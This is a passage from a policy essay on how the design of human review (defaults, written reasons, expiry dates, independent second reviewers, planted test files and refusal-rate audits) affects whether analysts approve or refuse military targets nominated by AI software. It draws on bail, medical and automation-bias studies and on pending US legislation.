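The experiment closest to targeting tested how people treat a machine's advice when disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing, which gives a baseline for procedures that make refusal harder. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia. In that earlier experiment, over-trust in the machine followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

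Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They had 10 seconds in some rounds and 7 in others, both shorter than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, which was right about half the time. They could keep their first answer or change it.

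| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice from the algorithm, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These results cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see all three features and check the advice themselves. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They were also much better at the task. The public's average practice score was 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an algorithm's. However, the difference is still large in the estimate adjusted for practice scores.

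Both groups seemed much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever keeps cadets from trusting a machine too much does not make them more willing to accept its advice when it is right.

The figures for rejecting good advice are probably too high, however. According to the study, they cover cases in which the algorithm contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals suggest that they include other cases too. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 altogether, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with advice from the algorithm. That makes roughly 520 rounds with advice, close to the published total of 516, so the total seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer when the algorithm agreed would be counted as having rejected good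 advice.

A rough correction is possible. The algorithm was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they were already right in 199 of those rounds and wrong in 59. The study counts 229 unchanged answers in those 258 rounds, so about 30 would be real rejections, or half of the 59. The same calculation for the public gives about 80 per cent. On this estimate, the cadets were better than the public at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice. The time limit may have made first answers less accurate, so the true figures could be quite different. But both groups probably held on to a wrong answer more often than they gave up a right one.

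That stubbornness may not carry over to targeting, because the participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in that first answer. An analyst reviewing a machine-nominated target sees the machine's answer first, so has no earlier answer to defend.

The algorithm in the experiment was also wrong half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors from over-trusting automation when it is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An analyst who has checked forty good nominations in a row might therefore defer more than the cadets did.

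Cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described their adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6 per cent). Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate under both descriptions (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but the same habit might make an officer who hears that Lavender is 90 per cent accurate more willing to accept a name, regardless of what that figure measures.

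The study cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, and 236 of the 529 whom the course director invited took part. The public had also done the task three years before the students, when most people had not yet used a chatbot. Familiarity with chatbots could change how much people trust an algorithm's advice, even though, as Kahn and colleagues point out, recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology.

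The task was easier than much of targeting. A cadet could compare the wing with a printed guide, but no guide shows how to identify a fighter standing behind a shop counter. The results also combine two errors that wrong advice could cause, calling a friendly aircraft an enemy and calling an enemy aircraft friendly. Only the first would risk a wrongful strike.

Distrusting a machine can lead to a wrongful strike too. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A procedure that made it harder to override the machine might have saved that aircraft, but the same kind of procedure makes a strike more likely when the machine nominates the target.

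Kahn and colleagues propose further experiments in which participants actively override or dismiss a recommendation. They also suggest testing how teams behave under standing procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An experiment could require half the cadets to fill in a form whenever they disagreed with a recommendation, to measure how much the form changes their answers.

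### Judges who had to give a reason

Kentucky judges making real bail decisions did have to give a reason for disagreeing with a recommendation. After an arrest, a court officer telephones a judge, describes the case, and gets a decision on bail within a few minutes. Since 1976 the state has also scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. The version used from March 2011, which the Minneapolis Fed reproduces, assigned points for answers to yes-or-no questions. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high.

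In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge could still require money, but had to give a reason. Saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough, according to Albright (2025) in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so Albright could use them as a comparison group in a dataset of about 131,000 cases.

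Judges had been releasing 31 per cent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The new policy raised that by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Part of the increase could have come from the scores, because the law also required judges to consider them, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using the scores in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they were not, Albright concludes that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in cases near the cut-off.

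Two comparisons support that conclusion. Defendants with 13 points pose nearly the same risk as those with 14, but only those with 13 got a recommendation for leniency. The gap in the rate of lenient decisions between defendants on either side of that line was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 afterwards. Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. The score gave judges no new information about them, but the rate of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

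The study cannot separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the duty to give a reason, because the law introduced both at once. Saying a few words is a small burden, so the recommendation probably accounted for most of the effect. If so, a machine's nomination could influence reviewers even when approving and refusing take the same steps, and a longer form for refusals would add to that influence.

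If lenient decisions rose from 31 to about 46 per cent, judges still demanded money in roughly half the cases where the state recommended against it. The effect may also have faded. The Intercept (2020) cites an earlier study that found a 13-point increase in release without money bail in the months after the change. The increase soon wore off, and Megan Stevenson, who studied the reform, said that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

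A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) likewise found that such reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many low-risk people were locked up. Bail decisions may still have changed, since some defendants who no longer had to pay might otherwise have paid and gone home. The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. If analysts in an army varied as much, whether the store was approved as a target would depend on which analyst opened the file.

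Easy overrides also have a drawback. In a presentation of the same research, Albright used Kentucky's records to show that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. A reason as short as "flight risk" does little to expose such a pattern. Reviewers who could refuse a target in two words might likewise give some people the benefit of the doubt more readily than others.

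Kentucky's recommendation favored leniency, whereas a machine's nomination favors the harsher course. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that advice can push people either way. In a large mid-Atlantic city, judges released far fewer defendants once scores crossed the line where the recommendation changed from release to detention, though they often overrode the recommendation on both sides of it. Albright also describes research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which found that when a calculation mistake made a recommended prison sentence too long or too short, it affected the sentence the judge imposed. This result is the most relevant to a wrongly nominated target, because the recommendation changed the outcome even though it was miscalculated.

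The choice of cut-off mattered in Kentucky too. The state recommended leniency for 90 per cent of defendants, although judges had been lenient with only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched what judges were already doing. An army makes a similar choice when it lowers its threshold for nominating people. If reviewers respond as the judges did, they will approve some people as targets whom they would have left alone without a nomination.

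Bail is only partly comparable to targeting. Unlike a strike, money bail can be reversed, and a defendant can ask another judge to reconsider it. The higher stakes of a strike might make reviewers more careful than a judge on a short telephone call, or more eager to share the responsibility with a machine.

### Doctors who had to write a reason

A randomised trial with doctors separated the effect of written reasons from that of a recommendation much better than Kentucky's law could. The 18-month trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers counted antibiotic prescriptions for illnesses such as flu and acute bronchitis, for which guidelines advise against them. All the clinicians received instruction on those guidelines. In some practices, doctors who prescribed an antibiotic saw a prompt to type a justification into the patient's record,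 while those who prescribed none did not have to explain why.

Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent of visits in practices with no intervention, and from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent in those with the written justification. After adjustment for earlier trends and the trial's other interventions, the estimated extra reduction was 7.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Because prescribing fell by 11 points without any prompt, studies that only compare "before" with "after" can mislead. An army might credit a new form with a change that was already happening.

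In a much smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing fell by 8.0 points among three clinicians who had to write justifications and by 8.6 points among four who did not. The margin of error for the three clinicians was 12 points either way, so chance could easily have hidden an effect, and the pilot neither confirms nor contradicts the large trial.

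The trial supports the idea that people choose an option less often when only that option requires a written reason. If the same held for targeting, requiring a form for refusals would reduce refusals. But the doctors' form discouraged prescriptions that went against the guidelines, so it helped doctors do what they already knew they should. The main result does not measure whether the form would also have discouraged prescriptions that patients needed, which would be closer to discouraging an analyst from correctly refusing a target.

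The effect of requiring a written reason probably depends on how good a reason the reviewer has. A doctor who prescribed an antibiotic for flu had no good reason to write down. An analyst with a photograph of customers carrying bread out of the store can justify a refusal in one line, so the form might hardly deter them. An analyst who merely finds the file unconvincing has much less to write, even though the presumption of civilian status is meant to settle that kind of doubt. A form that requires analysts to explain why something is not a target would therefore probably suppress refusals based on a lack of evidence more than refusals based on proof of civilian use.

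It is also unclear why the prompt worked. Doctors may have wanted to avoid the typing, been embarrassed to put a weak reason where colleagues could read it, or thought harder once they had to explain themselves. In targeting, software that drafted the reason would remove the obstacle if it was typing, but would help less if it was embarrassment, since the analyst would still have to put their name to the reason. If writing made doctors think harder, then in an army that asked for reasons only for refusals, analysts would give the extra thought only to refusals.

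The effect faded when the prompts stopped. According to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, inappropriate prescribing among doctors who had written justifications rose from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent over the following year, while in the control practices it fell from about 14 to 12 per cent. The gap between the groups shrank from about 8 points to about 2. The prompts seem to have changed what doctors did while they were in use, but not to have given most doctors a lasting habit. If an army abolished a one-sided form, much of the form's effect might likewise disappear within a year.

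Another group of doctors received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the practices' best performers. Their inappropriate prescribing fell by 5.2 percentage points more than the controls', and they had no forms to fill in. A year after the emails stopped, their rate had risen only from 4.8 to 6.3 per cent, and CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that only this group was still doing better than the controls. Comparison with colleagues could have as strong an effect in a targeting office. Israeli officers have described commanders pressing for numbers. If commanders praised the analysts who approved the most targets, they might reduce refusals for longer than a form would.

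The remaining group of doctors saw a list of other treatments when they went to prescribe an antibiotic. The list had no statistically significant effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful one. Showing doctors a better option may therefore do less than asking them to justify a worse one.

### Clerks who could hardly change the result

In the Polish job centres where some managers banned overrides, the official rules also hindered them. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* describes how clerks entered answers from fixed lists, including 22 possible answers to a question about the main obstacle to finding work. The algorithm then placed 2 per cent of people in the first category, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. According to the version published by the Berlin institute HIIG, the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, and people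 often took the category as a bar to particular kinds of help.

Poland offers weaker evidence than Kentucky or the antibiotic trial because there was no comparable group of clerks who could change a category easily. If clerks rarely changed a category, they might have agreed with the algorithm, lacked the time to question it, or given up because of the rules. It is equally unclear why reviewers agreed when an army reports that they upheld nearly all of a machine's nominations.

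The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that gathered statistics from 100 labour offices, wanted unemployed people to have a right to appeal against their category. An appeal lets the person with the most to lose, who often has the best information, help correct a mistake. The shopkeeper cannot appeal before a strike because the army does not tell him he is on a list. If the analyst finds it too much trouble to object, perhaps nobody else who knows about the nomination will have a reason to.

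### What happens when people do nothing

Most research on defaults concerns more ordinary choices, such as whether to save for a pension or buy green electricity. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies and found that making an option the default, so that people got it by doing nothing, increased its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. Roughly, if half of people would actively choose an option, about three-quarters would end up with it if it were the default. Defaults also tended to work better when people took them as a recommendation, and an analyst could easily see a target already on the strike list that way.

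The true average may be smaller, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so pooling published studies can exaggerate it. In 2022 Maier and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of studies of "nudges", small changes in how people see a choice, and found that the average effect almost disappeared after they corrected for this bias. Their analysis covered many kinds of nudge besides defaults, and the effects varied widely, so it does not show that defaults never work. But it is a good reason not to apply the figure of 0.68 to trained analysts.

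The dispute over whether defaults persuade reviewers matters less when staff are overloaded, because files that nobody opens get the default decision either way.

Kahn and colleagues cite several experiments in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results were the same. If silence counts as approval, an analyst who opens a file can let a strike on the store go ahead by doing nothing, and may feel less responsible for the deaths. The same bias would make it easier to leave a real weapons cache alone when silence counts as refusal. The experiments did not involve military reviewers, whose training and formal duties might weaken the bias.

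### Who gets the blame

Albright attributes the Kentucky results mainly to judges' fear of blame. In Albright's model, judges worry about mistakes the public can see, such as releasing someone who then commits a crime. When a bail demand keeps a harmless person in jail, nobody can observe that the person would have behaved well outside. A recommendation to release shifts part of the blame for a bad outcome from the judge to the legislature that made the recommendation.

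A recommendation to strike could similarly protect a reviewer from blame. If sharing the blame with a machine made a wrongful strike feel four times as bad as a missed target, instead of nine, the threshold for refusing in the earlier model would rise from 10 to 20 per cent. If refusing a target the machine had endorsed also made a missed target feel three times as bad as before, the threshold would rise to 43 per cent.

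Albright gives only anecdotal examples of that second effect. After a man released on low bail went on to kill, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment. A school therapist described the difficulty of disagreeing with a suicide-risk algorithm: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk". An analyst who refuses a target that scored 95 could similarly worry that someone might fire rockets from it.

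However, machines do not always protect their users from blame. The European Union paper on human oversight mentions Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A reviewer who expected to take all the blame for a wrongful strike would have less reason to rely on the nomination as an excuse. Which account fits an army depends on whether its investigators usually fault the software, the reviewer or nobody. Reviewers will probably learn this from what happened to their colleagues.

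Holding people accountable can make them more careful with automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had people perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. The researchers knew the right answers, so participants had good reason to look for them.

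Elected judges are a less encouraging example. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges who decided bail and faced competitive elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have protected the judges more than the public.

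The two studies are compatible if the effect of accountability depends on which mistakes people have to answer for. Participants in the flight task answered for any mistake. The judges answered to voters, who were likely to hear about a crime by someone on bail but not about a person who stayed in jail needlessly. Which mistakes a reviewer answers for depends on which ones the army can detect. If it records a dead shopkeeper as a fighter but can trace a rocket attack back to the reviewer who rejected a target, more accountability would push reviewers towards approval.

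## Would different defaults improve review, and what would they cost?

An army can reduce that pressure by changing the review so that analysts have less work to do if they doubt the store is a target and more if they want to strike it. Each change takes time or lets some real targets escape, and a change that works for the store may work badly for the van with its engine running.

### Reasons for approving

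If analysts had to give written reasons for approving the store as a target, the effect seen in the antibiotic trial would favour the shopkeeper. If they had to justify either approval or rejection, the two burdens would roughly cancel out, and the army would have a record of their reasons in both cases.

The questions on the form matter more than its length. An article on The Cove offers draft procedures for Australian units, which have no official standard yet for approving an AI's recommendations. In one draft, the operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about the data, and the commander acknowledges each. A commander can acknowledge "point nine four" without thinking about the target. In another, a legal officer asks five questions. The first is whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds independently of the AI,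 which nobody can answer by repeating the score. But in one scenario in the article, a legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice, which would leave six seconds per question.

Reviewers also come to fill in forms with stock phrases. After a week, every approval might read "activity consistent with military use", and a language model could expand that into a fluent paragraph in a second. An army can make this harder by requiring checkable facts, such as the date of the newest photograph and one piece of evidence the software did not use. An inspector who checked 30 forms a month against the photographs they cite would soon find any that were made up.

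A small staff could write reasons for every target. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites an Airwars count of 17,000 targets in 40 days of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, or 425 a day. At ten minutes each, writing the reasons would take about 71 hours a day, or six people working 12-hour shifts. The 1,000 American targets on the first day would have required 14 people. Reading the files properly would take far longer, but the army is already supposed to do that. For the van, a one-sentence voice recording would have to suffice.

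### Refusing with one click

Letting the analyst reject the store with one click and no explanation would remove the distortion that the refusal form caused in the earlier model.

The drawback is that nobody can learn much from an unexplained refusal. Engineers cannot tell whether the phone data, the drone pictures or an old map led the software to nominate the store, and the next analyst to get the file learns only that somebody once rejected the target. Some refusals will also be careless, and a supervisor could not identify them.

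An analyst could reject a target immediately and explain why at the end of the shift. If the explanation were optional, those who gave one would probably be mostly analysts with a photograph to support their decision, so engineers would learn least about rejections based on too little evidence in the file. If it were compulsory, an analyst might still approve a target to avoid ten minutes of typing at midnight.

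If the army asks reviewers to explain a random one in ten refusals, the expected effort in the model falls from 2 to 0.2, and the reviewer's threshold falls from 30 to 12 per cent. If it also samples one approval in ten, the threshold returns to 10 per cent, and engineers can compare explanations of approvals and refusals.

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a pending bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would collect some of these lessons. It would require an incident report whenever AI selects a target that conflicts with the rules of engagement or the commander's intent, even if nobody attacks it. A correct refusal could therefore leave a useful record, but it could also create work for the person who refused. The analyst who rejected the store might have to file a report that night, while one who wrongly approved it would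 not.

Software could avoid this by logging the refusal and sending it to a separate safety team. The bill somewhat supports this approach, since it would require the Pentagon to model its reporting on aviation safety systems where practicable. It would also let operators report concerns about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal, but it does not clearly protect an analyst who only refuses a target.

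### No strike unless somebody approves

When analysts had time for only 200 of 1,000 nominations, holding back the other 800 prevented 80 wrongful strikes but left 720 valid targets alone. Military critics can fairly ask what those 720 would do in the meantime, since one might be a rocket launcher that fires on a town that night.

Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that his forces were often "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts, so he favours using AI to help select targets. If unexamined nominations cannot proceed, much of what the software finds will also go unused.

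The weights in the model also change for the launcher. If missing it would be as bad as striking the wrong building, the threshold for refusing rises from 10 to 50 per cent. The law may not allow a strike with that much doubt, but the launcher clearly should not be reviewed after the store. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 nominations could be gone by nightfall. Analysts can read those first and still have time for 150 fixed sites that day. The other 800 would take four more days at 200 a day.

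That works only if the software stops nominating targets. If it adds another 1,000 every day, the backlog grows by 800 a day, and commanders will press the analysts to read faster. A rule against unexamined strikes could then produce examinations as short as the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described. An army that adopts this default also needs to limit nominations or hire analysts, and it needs a way to check whether the examinations are real.

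Missile defence is a reasonable exception, because a battery that waits for a distracted operator may fail to protect people. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would write human oversight into federal law but exempt missile defence systems. Kelly's U.S. Senate bill has a narrower exception for weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. Supervision matters even in missile defence, since the crew of the Vincennes thought they were defending their ship when they shot down an airliner.

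Another bill applies a version of this default to unmanned weapons. Under the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a drone that lost contact with its operators could not choose and attack a target that no authorised person had selected. It could still attack one that somebody had selected before the link failed.

### Approvals that expire

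Warnings about old intelligence did not protect the school at Minab, because commanders could bypass them. With a strict expiry date, the system would block an old entry until someone added new evidence. The commander who wanted the strike would then have to prove again that the target was valid, and an analyst with doubts would not have to prove anything.

A single age limit for every target would be a poor choice. Suppose 2 per cent of naval bases change use each year, but 20 per cent of shops and flats do. To keep the chance of a change below 5 per cent, staff would have to check the bases every two and a half years and the shops and flats every 12 weeks. If a list held 10,000 buildings and each check took half an hour, one round would take 5,000 hours. A yearly round would occupy about three full-time analysts, and a round every 12 weeks would occupy about 12.

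The worst time for entries to expire is the first day of a war. An army that had neglected its files could find most of its list blocked while the enemy was firing, and its staff would be tempted to renew thousands of entries in an afternoon using old photographs. A narrow exception would help with the blocked list by letting a named officer extend the approval of a particular launcher and record why. To prevent bulk renewals, the system could require an image taken after the last check, since a fixed building can usually wait for a new photograph.

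An army could also limit how long it trusts the software. The Cove proposes that Australia's defence department publish a rule on when a change to the model should trigger a new legal review of decision-support software. Kelly's bill would require retesting after a significant software update or a change in the operating environment, but only as part of certifying autonomous weapons, so it might not cover software that merely nominates targets. Conditions can matter as much as updates. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven's accuracy at identifying tanks fell by half in snow, to 30 per cent, so an approval based on summer tests would be much less reliable in a snowy winter.

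### A second reviewer who has not seen the score

A second opinion is most useful when the second reviewer does not know what the first decided. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominated targets are invalid, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the 900 valid ones. That leaves 20 wrongful strikes and 45 missed targets. If a second, equally accurate reviewer works independently and either reviewer can stop a strike, wrongful strikes fall to 4 and missed targets rise to about 88. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 225 missed targets to 124.

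If the second reviewer can see the machine's score and the first reviewer's approval, and defers to them half the time, 12 wrongful strikes remain instead of 4, so the army gets half the benefit of a second reviewer for the same cost.

A reviewer who cannot see the score may still not be independent, because the evidence in the file is mostly what led the software to nominate the store. An army could instead give the second reviewer an address and a recent image, ask what the building is, and mix in some ordinary buildings that nobody has nominated. This takes longer and would be too slow for the van.

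Two readings of every file would also halve the number of targets the same staff could examine, so most proposals reserve the second for certain cases. The Cove suggests requiring it when expected civilian harm exceeds a set level or when the recommendation comes from an ally, with a maximum delay. The draft leaves the details to each unit. The most important is whether the strike goes ahead if the delay runs out before the second reviewer responds, because a reviewer who was too busy to answer would then have approved it by default.

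Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, as Just Security describes it, would send uncertain or anomalous outputs for extra human review. That would catch mistakes flagged as uncertain but miss those with high confidence scores, and the store might have a score of 94. Schiff's U.S. Senate bill would require a commander's "independent review and analysis" before a covered weapon used force against previously unauthorised targets. The phrase does not specify whether a review counts as independent if the commander has already seen the score.

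### Planting targets whose status is known

Airports test whether screeners who check thousands of harmless bags are still paying attention by using software that inserts a false image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The screener learns immediately whether they caught it, and the supervisor gets a detection rate. The false images also make threats appear more often, which probably helps, because people in laboratory search experiments miss an item more often when it rarely appears.

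An army could do the same by slipping files on invalid targets into the analysts' queue. It would also need to plant valid targets, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Someone might bomb a planted target, so invented places with coordinates that no weapon will accept would be safer than real ones. A separate system should also remove each planted file before it reaches anyone who can order a strike.

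Analysts might also resent the extra files, or learn to spot them. Planted targets may also be easier to catch than real mistakes, since an army can only plant the kinds of error it already understands. Past cases would provide some harder test files. Just Security notes that the aid worker killed by the American strike in Kabul in 2021 had been loading water jugs into a car, and that a grandmother and three granddaughters killed by an Israeli missile near the Lebanese border in 2023 had also been handling water jugs. A test file could show a man lifting heavy containers into a car without saying what is in them.

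Small tests give only a rough estimate of any one analyst's detection rate. Someone who catches 16 of 20 planted targets could have a true rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. If a whole unit catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74 and 85 per cent. An office that reads 200 files a day could add ten planted files daily and reach 200 planted files in 20 days. The method would therefore be better for judging a unit's procedure than for punishing individuals, who would be more likely to cheat if their careers depended on the results.

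### What can a refusal rate show?

Armies could publish how often reviewers refuse a machine's nominations and how long they take, or let inspectors audit the figures. A low refusal rate looks like evidence of a rubber stamp, but reviewers will also refuse very little if the nominations are good. In this invented example, two units each refuse 2 per cent:

| | Careful unit, good software | Careless unit, poor software |
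|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Invalid nominations | 20 | 200 |
| Refused | 20 | 20 |
| Invalid targets approved | 0 | 196 |
| Planted invalid targets caught, out of 100 | 100 | 2 |

The first unit finds every invalid target. The second refuses files at random, so it catches only 4 invalid targets and refuses 16 valid ones. This difference shows up in their results on the planted targets but not in their refusal rates.

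Planted targets also make the refusal rate itself more useful. Let s be the share of planted invalid targets that reviewers refuse, f the share of planted valid targets that they wrongly refuse, and R their refusal rate for real nominations. If q is the share of real nominations that are invalid, then R = sq + f(1 − q), which rearranges to:

q = (R − f) / (s − f)

If reviewers refuse 80 per cent of the planted invalid targets, 2 per cent of the planted valid ones and 10 per cent of real nominations, then about 10 per cent of real nominations are invalid, as are about 2.3 per cent of the real targets they approve. The careless unit refuses 2 per cent of both kinds of planted target, so the formula divides by zero, and the unit's refusals can't be used to estimate how often the software is wrong. The estimate assumes that planted targets are about as hard to judge as real ones, so it should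 come with a wide margin of error.

Review times have similar limits. Twenty seconds may be enough to review a tank in an open field, and an analyst can leave a file open for an hour while answering the radio. Times are most useful at the extremes. If half the approvals of occupied buildings took less than 30 seconds, for example, a commander would have trouble showing that anyone had read the files.

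If officials set a minimum refusal rate, reviewers could meet it by refusing at random. Publishing detailed figures could also show an enemy when reviewers were overwhelmed, or which disguises worked. An army could give the detailed figures to inspectors with security clearance and publish broad totals some months later.

Congress may already be moving towards collecting the data needed to work out a refusal rate. Both the Kelly and Schiff bills would require records of target selection data, decision logic and what human operators did, in enough detail for "post-engagement review". But a refused target leads to no engagement, so if staff keep records only for strikes, nobody will be able to calculate the rate.

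### What legislators and international bodies propose

The annual American defence bill is the most likely route to new rules. The Senate committee's version would require AI used in targeting to leave commanders with "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. It would also sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgement they need, and have people trained to question or override a system's output. Just Security found that the proposals in Congress do not yet specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. A commander could have ultimate responsibility for a strike on the store whether silence counted as approval or rejection.

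The House version would instead make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09, its main directive on autonomous weapons, to software for jobs such as target development and recommending attacks. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In the same article, Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but warned that needless controls would lead to missed opportunities and that the challenge would be loosening them in time as AI improved. Regular tests with planted targets would give officials grounds for loosening or keeping a rule.

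Testing needs money and staff, however. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon office that would do much of it faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The bill is also unfinished. As of mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate version had only committee approval (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

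President Trump has separately ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but no new version seems to be public. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that Congress should set a minimum level of human involvement by law, because the most urgent problem is the spread of AI through military operations generally, rather than fully autonomous weapons. A later defence secretary would also find a legal minimum harder to remove than a directive.

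Outside experts have also pressed Congress on this. Witnesses from groups including Amnesty International and the Carnegie Endowment spoke at a House hearing on 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards for civilians. Officials can simply say yes when asked whether a human approves every target, but they would find it harder to give a reassuring answer about how many known invalid targets their reviewers caught last month unless somebody had measured it.

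International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed a draft United Nations text that combines bans with regulation and stresses the role of humans in the use of force. Forty-two states had called for "meaningful human control" in those talks a year earlier, according to The Cove. An agreement limited to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves would probably not cover software that nominates targets for an analyst to approve or reject. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for separate UN discussions in June, discusses such software, including Israel's tools in Gaza.

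Wolf lists the Red Cross's April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General among the works that stress precautions in verifying targets when armies use decision-support software, and adds that discussion of those precautions has focused on the human operator's time, knowledge and biases. An expiry date that blocks an old file is a different kind of precaution, because it works even when the analyst on duty is tired.
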